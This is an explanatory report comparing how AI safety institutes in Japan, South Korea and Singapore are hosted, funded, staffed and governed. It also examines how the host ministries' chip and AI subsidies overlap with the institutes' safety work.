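# AI safety institutes hosted by industry-promotion bodies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

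## What are the three institutes, and who hosts them?

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies the risks of artificial intelligence systems, tests those systems and writes guidance on them, usually without power to regulate anyone. Staff put fixed lists of questions to chatbots and attack systems on purpose to find their faults, which is called red teaming. They also watch AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with other software as well as answering questions) work through long jobs in a closed virtual environment. The guidance consists mostly of voluntary manuals for companies. Institutes also do their own research, on topics from known attacks on AI systems to users' emotional dependence on chatbots, and run joint tests with counterparts abroad. They normally cannot keep a product off the market. Kim Myung-joo, who directs the South Korean institute, said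 in a November 2026 interview with the news site ZDNet Korea (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*) that his institute neither licenses releases nor halts them. It supplies evidence, he said, and companies and the government decide whether a model is released and with which functions.

The first institutes grew out of diplomacy around the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2024), of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, say the summit drew in other governments. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan set up institutes and agreed to cooperate on testing frameworks for advanced AI, standards, and exchanges of information and staff. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, which South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted jointly, the South Korean government committed to setting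 up its own institute. In the same month, Singapore made a university centre its AI safety institute. The institutes held the first meeting of an international network in November 2024. According to slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), its members are now the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. In December 2025 they agreed to call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

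Here, "host" means the ministry, agency or university that an institute sits inside and through which its money and staff pass. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all turned to the part of government that builds up the national technology industry for their institutes, but their chains of control differ a good deal. Japan comes closest to having a single ministry hold both the chip subsidies and the safety body, though it also has the most ministries involved.

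### Japan

In May 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. In February 2024 the Japanese government opened the first of the three institutes, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations as joint founders. The number of ministries and agencies has since risen to 12. The five organisations, which do research or technical work, are RIKEN (a large natural-science laboratory), the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and IPA.

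Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is hosted by IPA, a public agency under both the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which makes Japan's industrial policy, and the Digital Agency, which leads the government's own digital reform. For most of its history IPA has been called the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still uses that name. J-AISI's slides of July 2026 mostly call it the Innovation Platform Agency.

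J-AISI is linked to the cabinet by an administrative line and a policy line. On the administrative line, METI and the Digital Agency oversee IPA, which houses the J-AISI secretariat, where the staff work. The policy line runs through the Cabinet Office, with the AI Strategic Headquarters at the top. The government set up the headquarters on 1 September 2025 with the Prime Minister as head, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies, and all the other ministers as members. The Cabinet Office provides the headquarters' secretariat and leads the Council of AISI, an interministerial body that reviews government policy on AI safety and to which J-AISI reports its plans and results. Under the council, a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's executive director assesses the institute's projects.

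The council has 12 member ministries and agencies. They include the Cabinet Office, METI, the Digital Agency, the National Police Agency, and the ministries for internal affairs and communications, foreign affairs, education and science, health and labour, agriculture, land and transport, and defence. The Cabinet Secretariat's national security and cybersecurity offices also belong, and together count as one member. METI therefore has one of 12 seats in the council's policy discussions, but a much closer hold on the agency that does the work. Which matters more depends on money and appointments, and can't be determined from an organisation chart.

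The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) complains about its own layered structure in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It calls itself a "virtual organization" that must follow the differing information rules of many member bodies, under a governance system that makes it "difficult to respond flexibly and promptly". Limits on civil servants' pay and conditions add to its trouble in recruiting. The same report describes the British institute as a unit inside a ministry, an arrangement meant to bring policy and technical decisions together.

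J-AISI's legal basis is a joint decision of ministries. Parliament passed an AI Act in 2025, but the Cabinet Office's published text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, has four chapters (general provisions, basic measures, a basic plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters), none of which is about the institute. J-AISI's closest link to the Act is the basic plan that the cabinet adopted under it on 23 December 2025. The plan provides for a "fundamental strengthening" of J-AISI, including an immediate increase to about twice its existing staff. On 31 March 2026 the institute put its staff at about 30, including part-timers, compared with about 200 at the British institute and about 60 at the American one.

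J-AISI's executive director since 2024 is Akiko Murakami, who began her career at IBM Japan's research laboratory. She is also an executive of the insurer Sompo Japan and, since 2025, group chief data officer of its parent, Sompo Holdings. J-AISI's slides of July 2026 list both Sompo posts as current, so she is not a METI official and does not work at the institute full time. Her three deputies are Satoshi Sekine, Suguru Nishimura (also secretary general) and Kenji Hiramoto. In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, covering strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI in business. The July chart shows three, covering strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

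### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) presented its plan for an AI safety institute on 18 October 2024 to the Information and Communication Strategy Committee, a 25-member body that includes the Prime Minister and other ministers. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* (2024) reports that officials had first visited the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan to see how institutes there worked. MSIT proposed a new organisation inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), with separate divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology, and an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The institute opened on 27 November 2024.

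ETRI is a state-funded laboratory that has long helped build up South Korea's electronics and telecoms sector. *50주년 ETRI, 새 반세기 비전 제시* (Kim Young-jun, 2026), an Electronic Times article on the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary, credits it with core technologies that laid the groundwork for national growth after its founding in 1976. Park Se-woong, who became its president in mid-2026, told reporters that September that ETRI would move away from its dependence on government-commissioned projects and concentrate on research the state needs, with AI at the centre (Song, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환"*). The safety institute is a small unit within this large laboratory.

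South Korea's chain of control has fewer branches than Japan's. MSIT, the main ministry in day-to-day matters, oversees ETRI, which contains the institute. A presidential council on national AI strategy sits above the ministries and coordinates policy; MSIT launched it in its present form in September 2025. The institute has its own connection to that level, since its *AI Safety Policy* page lists among its duties work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, the council's forerunner. But South Korea has no council devoted solely to its institute, comparable to J-AISI's council of 12 ministries and agencies.

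South Korea's institute has a statute behind it, unlike Japan's. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) contents list for the amended version, Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" and MSIT is listed as the responsible ministry. The institute had already been open for a month when the Assembly voted. Short accounts nevertheless tend to describe the Act as its origin, as does the introduction to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

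Lee (2026) writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, that the science minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" an AI safety institute. On its face, this wording would allow the present unit in ETRI, a free-standing body or a different host, so the Act secures the function more firmly than this particular organisation. The neighbouring article provides for an AI Policy Center, which, Lee writes, the government had yet to act on by July 2026.

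Kim Myung-joo was still the institute's director on 19 November 2026, a week before its second anniversary. He says its staff have carried out the safety evaluation for the state-backed project to build a Korean foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products) and have taken part in assessments before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly put AI into use. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (Jung, 2026), an Electronic Times report on a visit to the institute, describes tests of Korean and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents. MSIT is a partner in some of the work. On 12 November 2026 the ministry and the institute jointly launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and hazards, which the institute then checks.

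The institute's size is less certain. The plan in October 2024, two years ago, was for it to open with 10 ETRI employees and some secondees from other institutions, then add about 20 people from 2025, for a total of about 30.

### Singapore

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened on 1 November 2022 to work on "trust tech", meaning technologies that make digital services more trustworthy, and it already had a five-year grant of S$50 million from two public funders. It took on AI safety while continuing its earlier work, which includes training researchers and helping companies bring trust technologies to market.

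One of the two funders is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both develops and regulates the digital and media industries. It is a statutory board, an agency that parliament creates by law, and it answers to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, IMDA is the institute's "overall government agency" and develops baseline policy, deals with foreign institutes and governments, and partners the Digital Trust Centre on the technical work. The other funder, the National Research Foundation, pays for research across many fields.

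Either NTU or IMDA could reasonably be called the host of the Singapore institute. The researchers work at NTU, outside the civil service, under Professor Lam Kwok Yan, whom the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page (in a copy of February 2026) lists as executive director. IMDA handles policy and represents the institute abroad. In practice, a foreign official seeking an agreement with the institute will talk to IMDA, and a scientist who wants to compare test results will talk to people at NTU. METI and MSIT each oversee the body that houses their country's institute, whereas IMDA is itself half of Singapore's.

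The technical half has done a good deal of joint testing, much of it in languages other than English. It translated local safety benchmarks with J-AISI, checked with the Canadian institute whether AI models that grade other models do so consistently across languages, and worked with the Korean institute to look for data leaks when agents carry out routine tasks.

### The three side by side

The entries below carry the date to which they apply, since heads and headcounts change.

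| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | 27 November 2024 | May 2024 (role given to a centre that opened in November 2022) |
| Host | IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency | ETRI, under MSIT | Digital Trust Centre at NTU, with IMDA as lead agency |
| Legal basis | Joint decision of ministries; cabinet plan of December 2025 | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Government designation |
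| Head | Akiko Murakami (July 2026) | Kim Myung-joo (November 2026) | Lam Kwok Yan, as head of the centre (February 2026) |
| Staff | About 30, full- and part-time (March 2026) | About 30 planned (October 2024) | No figure on the institute's or the centre's "About Us" page |
| Source for head and staff | Japan AI Safety Institute (head); Japan AI Safety Institute (staff) | Kim Dong-won (head); Asia Business Daily (staff) | Digital Trust Centre (head) |

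### Four senses of independence

Whether an institute with such a host can be independent depends on what "independent" means. Four senses matter for these cases, and an institute can be independent in one sense but not the others.

An institute has independent *legal status* if a law creates it as a separate organisation, with duties that a minister cannot remove by administrative decision. None of the three institutes meets this definition. The Korean institute comes closest because its function is in the AI Basic Act, but it is still part of ETRI. J-AISI and the Singapore institute depend on decisions that the executive made and could reverse.

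*Money* concerns who sets the budget, whose accounts it passes through, and how far ahead the institute can count on it. A multi-year grant protects an institute better than an annual request that competes with the host's other plans. Supplementary budgets (extra money that a parliament approves during the fiscal year) protect it least, because they are not guaranteed to recur.

*Staff* concerns who appoints the head, who employs everyone else, and where they go afterwards. A secondee who will return to a ministry or laboratory has reasons to keep on good terms with it. The Korean institute opened with ETRI employees and secondees. Murakami's career lies outside METI, which gives her some distance from the ministry but not from business, since she holds a senior post in a private company while running a public body.

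*Control over what is tested and published* covers who picks the systems to examine, who sets the questions, and whether findings can come out against the wishes of the host or a company. At J-AISI the director chairs the committee that assesses projects, but the Cabinet Office and the ministries set the policy that those projects serve. Companies can also limit an institute's work, even if its ministry gives it full freedom. In his November 2026 interview, Kim Myung-joo named access to models as a task still ahead of his institute. He said companies do not invite it in merely because it wants to run an evaluation, and that it will have to obtain access through diplomacy and legislation.

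## Do the host ministries also run the chip and AI subsidies?

Japan's host ministry, METI, runs both the country's chip subsidies and its main industrial support for AI models. In 2026 it used IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI, to buy shares in a chipmaker. In South Korea, MSIT leads most of the AI programmes but shares responsibility for chip support with the trade and industry ministry and state lenders. In Singapore, IMDA promotes AI, while an agency under a different ministry handles chip factories.

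The level at which industry promotion and AI safety overlap matters as much as whether they overlap. They may share only a minister, who has many other responsibilities. If they share a bureau, the same officials handle both. If they share an agency, they also have the same management. Japan has all three overlaps, though the agency-level one covers only part of the subsidy money.

### Japan's chip money

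Japan once had about half of the world chip market and now has less than a tenth, according to METI's April 2026 slides for its subcommittee on next-generation semiconductors. METI wants companies that make chips in Japan to sell more than 15 trillion yen of chips a year by 2030, three times the 2020 figure.

Some of the money goes to established manufacturers to build plants in Japan. The best-known recipient is TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Its Kumamoto subsidiary, in which Sony's chip division and the car-parts maker Denso hold minority stakes, can draw up to 476 billion yen for a first plant and up to 732 billion yen for a second, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025). The first plant began shipping in December 2024, and the second should follow in late 2027. By October 2025 the METI minister had approved seven such plans, the other five for memory chips in Mie, Iwate and Hiroshima,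 and the government had budgeted about 2.2 trillion yen for all seven.

METI also supports Rapidus, a new company that intends to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips at Chitose in Hokkaido from fiscal 2027. TSMC began making that generation in volume at the end of 2025. METI took Rapidus into a research programme in November 2022 with a first-year funding ceiling of 70 billion yen. According to METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), the ceilings for fiscal 2022 to 2025 came to about 1.72 trillion yen, and the ministry has approved another 631.5 billion for fiscal 2026. The total of about 2.35 trillion yen is almost twice what TSMC can draw for both Kumamoto plants.

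Most chip subsidies pass through NEDO, METI's funding agency for industrial research. JEITA (2026), the electronics industry's trade association, puts NEDO's chip-related funds at more than 6 trillion yen. NEDO has no part in housing J-AISI, so the only link between these subsidies and the safety institute is that both fall under METI.

Since November 2024 the Japanese government has planned its support for chips and AI together, in a framework worth more than 10 trillion yen up to fiscal 2030. About 6 trillion is for subsidies and research contracts, and at least 4 trillion is for financial support such as equity and loan guarantees. According to METI's April slides, the budgets from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to the fiscal 2026 draft budget total 3.29 trillion yen.

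### IPA as a shareholder

IPA's usual work includes computer-security advice and the national examinations for IT engineers. It gained a role in chip finance through a bill that METI announced in February 2025 and parliament passed the same year, which amended the law setting out IPA's duties, the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing*, IPA may now invest money in a chipmaker that METI has selected, contribute buildings or equipment to it, and guarantee its bonds and loans. It may also guarantee the debts of companies that install large servers and cooling equipment, so its support can extend to the computing capacity on which AI models run.

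METI had to choose the chipmaker by public call, and Rapidus applied. In late October 2025 the minister consulted the Industrial Structure Council, an advisory body. On 18 November the council judged Rapidus's plan suitable and asked the government and IPA to monitor how the company carries it out. METI selected Rapidus three days later.

IPA first bought shares in Rapidus in February 2026. It put in 100 billion yen and 32 companies put in 167.6 billion, which made the government the largest shareholder, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). IPA added 150 billion yen on 5 June. Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) gives the total as 250 billion yen. That is roughly a tenth of what the state has committed to the company, including research money. The government is also considering giving Rapidus state-owned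 assets at the production site in exchange for more equity, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026).

The agency that houses the safety institute, IPA, has owned part of a chipmaker since February 2026, but it has little discretion over the holding. Its operating standards for this work, *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), require it to consult the METI minister and obtain consent each time it decides to invest, use its rights as a shareholder, sell shares or guarantee a debt. They also require it to generally respect the company's own business decisions.

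The government normally limits its share of the votes in Rapidus to 11.5%. IPA also holds a golden share, which lets it veto certain decisions, and non-voting shares that it can convert into voting shares if the company gets into serious trouble. METI's criteria for conversion include likely insolvency, the long absence of senior managers, accounting fraud and false reports to the government. The minister must also judge that talks with the company would not solve the problem. Jiji Press reported in June that conversion would give the government up to 60% of the votes. Earlier in the year, Rapidus's finance chief had put the figure at two-thirds or more.

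The minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus "a cornerstone of the government's growth-oriented investment strategy" when he announced the June purchase. He has said repeatedly that the project must succeed.

### Japan's support for AI models

The Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) is METI's programme for companies that develop AI. It began in February 2024, the month J-AISI opened. METI pays part of the computing bill for training foundation models, and the terms became less generous to small firms after the first round (METI, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, 2025).

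| GENIAC round | Period | Small firms and start-ups | Large firms | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 February to 15 August 2024 | Fixed grant | Half | Computing on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure |
| Second | Six months between 18 October 2024 and 30 April 2025 | Two-thirds | Half | Computing from any provider; preparation of data |
| Third | Six months between 1 August 2025 and 28 February 2026 | Two-thirds | Half | As in the second round |

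METI meant the first round to give Japanese developers basic experience, and by its count more than 300 people gained some. The later rounds favour models that businesses can use. GENIAC now also pays for shared data sets and robot models, and its latest group of specialised-model projects has 16 firms, according to METI's July slides, *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介* (2026). Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, is adapting an open model to Japanese institutions and customs. The telecoms company KDDI is building a model that interprets drone footage for inspections and disaster response.

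The fiscal 2026 budget sets aside a much larger sum, 387.3 billion yen, for a multimodal foundation model (one that handles images, sound and sensor readings as well as text) for use in robots. METI counts this money under the same 10-trillion-yen framework as the Rapidus shares. The education and science ministry also spends on AI, paying for research at universities and at RIKEN, but METI has the programmes that build up companies.

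Some of the promotion money has gone to safety. GENIAC's 2025 prize contest offered about 780 million yen in three categories, one of them for ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI. NTT West won that category with a system to protect rights in voices and other content, ahead of an NTT Docomo Business tool that filters a model's Japanese output and a Trend Micro defence against AI agents misusing tools. METI dropped the separate safety category for the 2026 contest, which has two themes, labour shortages in essential services and model-building by students.

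### One division for chips, AI and J-AISI

METI's October 2025 slides on AI come from its AI Industry Strategy Office, part of the Information Industry Division in the Commerce and Information Policy Bureau. Their title translates as "Securing Japan's AI industrial competitiveness, and AI safety". The first half covers GENIAC and help for Japanese AI firms abroad. In later slides, METI introduces J-AISI and commits to supporting it, mainly on the technical side, with the help of national laboratories. One of them, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, is developing tools to evaluate AI safety in home care, factory robots and smart cities.

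The Information Industry Division also wrote that month's slides on chip policy, including the figures for Kumamoto, and the bureau above it reports on Rapidus to METI's advisers. One division therefore presents the chip subsidies, the AI subsidies and METI's dealings with J-AISI. This is stronger evidence of overlap than the ministry's position on an organisation chart because it concerns the officials who do the work, but it doesn't show how they weigh these responsibilities against one another.

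J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, also takes part in the investment planning. In February 2026 the government set up a working group on AI and semiconductors, as part of its national growth strategy, to draft a roadmap for public and private investment. The METI minister and the minister for AI strategy chair the group. Murakami is one of its ten outside members, and METI's list gives her posts at both Sompo and J-AISI. The other outside members include Atsuyoshi Koike, the president of Rapidus, as well as a co-founder of Sakana AI and the head of ABEJA. Sakana AI and ABEJA are both in GENIAC's latest group.

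Murakami is the only one of the ten whose listed post concerns safety. Her seat lets J-AISI give its views before the money is committed, but she also shares responsibility for a plan to expand the industry.

How much IPA's Rapidus shares matter for J-AISI is debatable. J-AISI examines AI systems and Rapidus makes chips, so a bad result for a chatbot would not directly affect the value of IPA's holding. But METI justifies investing in chips and AI together by arguing that a stronger chip supply helps Japanese firms develop and use AI, and that their use of AI then creates demand for chips. If so, IPA gains as a shareholder when AI spreads quickly. GENIAC is a more immediate problem, because through it METI funds the kind of product that J-AISI exists to examine. Neither link is evidence that anyone has pressured the institute.

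### South Korea

MSIT has broad influence over AI programmes but much less over chips. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) reports that the ministry briefed the president in December 2025 on its plans for 2026, when the country's AI budget would be 9.9 trillion won (6.7 billion dollars), nearly three times the previous year's. Not all of that money goes through MSIT.

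The national AI action plan of February 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, which MSIT issued with the presidential council on AI strategy, is a better measure of MSIT's role. The plan contains 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. MSIT has 121 of them, followed by the education ministry with 32 and the trade and industry ministry with 31.

MSIT's largest tasks concern computing power. It is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced GPUs, the processors used to train and run most AI models, by the end of 2028, and to draw up a scheme for allocating them by the end of 2026. The December briefing gave a figure of 260,000, which appears to include GPUs that companies will buy for themselves. MSIT also planned to start building a National AI Computing Center in 2026.

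The ministry is using the same resources to get a Korean foundation model built. Five selected companies were to develop the first version, which MSIT intended to release as open source, aiming for it to rank among the world's ten best models. MSIT sponsors the model, acquires the processors for large training runs and oversees ETRI, whose safety institute evaluated the project. This ties promotion to testing more closely than IPA's Rapidus shares do, because the South Korean institute is testing a product that its own ministry has paid for.

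The action plan also gives MSIT a research body that would rank well above the safety institute in status. By the end of 2026 the ministry is to found a national superintelligence laboratory (a provisional name) to work on artificial general intelligence and other leading technologies. The drafters want a specialised institution with long-term public responsibility for the field, and they ask MSIT to guarantee its independence in the founding plan.

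The plan describes chip policy as "scattered" among ministries and coordination as urgent. MSIT is responsible for research and early demand. It is to set up a scheme for testing Korean AI chips, train engineers, establish research centres and plan government purchases of domestic chips up to 2030. It must consult the trade and industry ministry on much of this, and it was to form a joint coordinating body on AI chips by the end of 2026.

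The trade and industry ministry leads on the chip industry. It must write the plan for raising South Korea's share of the world market for system chips, which process data rather than store it, from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. The plan is meant to cover chip design companies, their customers and their sales abroad. The science ministry (MSIT) has even less to do with manufacturing. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pay for most of their own plants, and the state helps mainly with tax credits and loans from lenders such as the Korea Development Bank, over which MSIT has no authority.

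Safety work is also less concentrated than the institute's position suggests. The action plan assigns the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, a red-teaming scheme for public-sector AI, due by mid-2027. The agency is to work with MSIT and the privacy regulator on the scheme.

### Singapore

The clearest example of IMDA's promotion of AI is MERaLiON (Multimodal Empathetic Reasoning and Learning in One Network), a language model for Southeast Asia. The Institute for Infocomm Research built it with IMDA's support, TechNode Global reported in May 2025. That institute belongs to A*STAR, a public research agency under the Ministry of Trade and Industry, so the national model is a joint effort of two ministries. MERaLiON works in English, Mandarin and Singlish, and by May 2025 also in Malay, Tamil, Thai, Indonesian and Vietnamese. It can also recognise emotion. Users had downloaded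 the first version, released in December 2024, more than 90,000 times.

IMDA also wants companies to use the model. It launched a MERaLiON Consortium with the Institute for Infocomm Research, whose members include the bank DBS, the ride-hailing company Grab, Microsoft Singapore, BytePlus and several government bodies. Members are to develop applications such as multilingual customer support and systems that detect a speaker's emotional state. Separate IMDA schemes encourage small firms to adopt approved digital products, some of which use AI.

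Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the consortium the same day she signed a joint statement with her French counterpart on cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes. The launch announcement also covered an update to AI Verify, the government's framework for testing AI systems. The framework now addresses generative AI, and Singapore has matched it to guidance from the American standards institute.

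IMDA therefore backs a model, recruits companies to use it and is the lead agency for the Singapore institute. As a regulator of the digital sector, it can also make demands of companies, which neither IPA nor ETRI can do. The researchers who run the tests work at NTU, which partly separates testing from IMDA's other roles.

Chips are outside IMDA's remit. The Economic Development Board, which seeks foreign investment through tax incentives and grants, deals with chipmakers that want to build in Singapore. Like A*STAR, it answers to the Ministry of Trade and Industry. The Board and IMDA, which leads the safety institute, have no minister in common below the Prime Minister, so Singapore's chip funding and safety institute do not fall under one ministry.

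### Who runs what

| Country | Chip support | AI support | Home of the safety body | How far they coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | METI, mostly through NEDO; share purchases and guarantees through IPA | METI (GENIAC, multimodal model for robots) | IPA, under METI and the Digital Agency | Chips, AI and safety meet in METI; IPA holds both the Rapidus shares and J-AISI |
| South Korea | Trade and industry ministry and state lenders; MSIT for research and purchases of Korean AI chips | MSIT (GPUs, computing centre, foundation model) | ETRI, under MSIT | AI and safety meet in MSIT; chip manufacturing is elsewhere |
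| Singapore | Economic Development Board, under the Ministry of Trade and Industry | IMDA, with A*STAR (MERaLiON) | Digital Trust Centre at NTU, with IMDA as lead agency | AI and safety meet in IMDA; chip investment is under another ministry |

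## How much money do the institutes get, and who decides it?

J-AISI has depended mainly on supplementary budgets. The fiscal 2024 one gave it 380 million yen, and the fiscal 2025 one provides 8.8 billion yen to strengthen it, though part of that goes to other bodies. South Korea raised its institute's funding sharply for 2026, but in September 2026 only six people there were doing technical evaluations. The Singapore institute shares a S$50 million grant that predates its safety role by a year and a half.

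The Cabinet Office held the 8.8 billion yen for safety in its budget, and METI, which also spends heavily on chips, wrote the terms for spending at least part of it.

### How money reaches J-AISI

Japan's fiscal year starts on 1 April. Ministries send their requests for the regular budget to the Finance Ministry at the end of August. Finance officials adjust them, the cabinet approves a draft in late December, and parliament debates it in the new year. A supplementary budget, which provides one-off money, takes less time. The cabinet adopts an economic package, usually in the autumn, ministries add projects to it, and parliament can approve the money within weeks.

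J-AISI can't apply directly to the Finance Ministry for money. Its funding passes through IPA, which relies on METI for its operating grant, the lump sum that keeps the agency running. When IPA requests regular money for J-AISI, it therefore has to satisfy METI officials before Finance Ministry officials see the request. Alternatively, the Cabinet Office can put money for J-AISI in its own budget and transfer it to METI, which pays it to IPA.

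Japan's regular budget has offered J-AISI little. In fiscal 2025 it included about 600 million yen for AI safety work centred on J-AISI, compared with 178 billion yen for AI innovation, according to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office. For fiscal 2026 the Cabinet Office requested 680 million yen under a new item for J-AISI and its partner bodies to help make the use of AI agents secure. Neither the 600 million nor the 680 million yen was for J-AISI alone.

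### What the 8.8 billion yen covers

Japan's economic package of November 2025 included money to strengthen J-AISI. The Cabinet Office (2025) listed this funding with other projects under the AI Act, including a generative-AI trial for regional banks, technology for AI-equipped shipyards and a method for judging the safety of self-driving systems. Its summary of the package's AI spending shows the whole group as a single pool of 34.1 billion yen.

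The figure of 8.8 billion yen comes from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a paper of 7 April on how to strengthen J-AISI. It lists four uses for the money:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, which J-AISI will pass on to companies;
- safety guidelines for AI agents, and tools for checking them;
- research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, which the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) will carry out on commission, together with guidelines and work towards international standards;
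- studies on how to evaluate frontier models, agents and AI in robots before release, as a step towards a dedicated test bed.

The paper also lists computing power among the aims. But the test bed entry is for preparatory studies, so the money doesn't necessarily pay for a working facility. Because of the AIST item, J-AISI itself will have less than 8.8 billion yen to spend. The new sum is 23 times the previous 380 million yen, but J-AISI's own resources will grow by less than that.

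### One grant, from the Cabinet Office to a contractor

METI's January 2026 project plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, describes how one grant reaches J-AISI. The money comes from BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme that pays ministries to turn research into products and services. The Cabinet Office transfers it to METI, which adds it to the operating grant it pays IPA. J-AISI, inside IPA, uses it to commission work from private companies.

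The Cabinet Office could approve or refuse the project, but METI wrote the plan. The ministry defined the work, set the targets and made one of its own office heads programme director. J-AISI's deputy directors Kenji Hiramoto and Suguru Nishimura lead the work at IPA. METI therefore set the terms on which J-AISI received the money, although the sum never appeared in the ministry's own budget.

The contractors are to study the security problems of systems in which several AI agents work together, and to produce a guide and a tool for testing such systems. They are also to write data sets of matched questions and answers for training and testing models. The targets are one guide, one tool, three data sets, one evaluation program and the design of a scheme for certifying AI systems. The schedule starts with contracts and paperwork in January 2026 and ends in March 2027.

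A second grant reaches METI the same way and is then split in two. According to METI, one part goes to IPA for J-AISI's working groups with industry, which are trying out safety checks on a robot that carries orders in a café and on a small, remotely supervised vehicle that drives itself on public roads. The other part goes to AIST, which shares the work with universities, companies and other research bodies. AIST has to test its methods on four products or services, two in home support and two in collaborative robots, and report the results to J-AISI by March 2027. The plan names one METI official as responsible for both parts. METI's plans don't give the amount of either grant, so they don't show how much of the 8.8 billion yen J-AISI controls.

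### Two hundred staff, or sixty, or a hundred

The Japanese government has used three staffing goals for J-AISI in quick succession. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters to aim for 200 people, "on a par with the UK", but set no date. She asked the METI minister and the minister for AI strategy to gather them from every ministry, industry and universities. Four days later, the goal in the cabinet's basic plan was only to double the staff.

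The Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper turned these statements into a roadmap. Under it, J-AISI would grow to 60 people during fiscal 2026 and to 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap goes no further than 100, which is half the Prime Minister's figure.

J-AISI was expanding from 31 staff to 60. Some of the 31 also work at IPA or RIKEN, so the full-time equivalent is lower. J-AISI was recruiting engineers and researchers, and since mid-February the Cabinet Office had been asking ministries to lend it 13 officials for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026.

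| Work | Officials requested |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| Running the organisation: planning, contracts, personnel, dealings with ministries and companies | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with institutes abroad | 1 |
| Surveys of how people develop and use AI | 1 |

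All 13 secondees would be of assistant-director or section-chief rank. If they all came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and would still need 16 more to reach its first target. Secondees at this level can write guidance and manage contracts, but three security posts are not enough to form a team that can probe frontier models.

The extent of the expansion by late 2026 is uncertain. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), AISI Japan's slides of 1 July, gives no headcount. The latest firm figure is 31, from the April paper.

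### What the small staff could and couldn't do

The Cabinet Office ends the same paper by saying that J-AISI lacks the research resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, while institutes in other leading countries have test beds and computing power and examine frontier models before release. J-AISI hasn't become the command centre for the national laboratories either, but uses what they produce. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a data set for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI has not examined models for deliberate malfunctions, political steering or backdoors, which are hidden ways for an attacker to control a system.

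The Cabinet Office says that because J-AISI is short of people and money, it has produced only safety guides for companies, such as its manuals on evaluation and red teaming.

AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese edition of J-AISI's annual report, describes an evaluation tool that the institute published in September 2025, with source code and test data that anyone may use and adapt. About ten companies then joined a task force to improve it. The Cabinet Office also mentions a tool of this kind, but counts it as outsourced work because J-AISI had NEC and others build it. Both accounts agree that J-AISI has had few people who could build such a tool.

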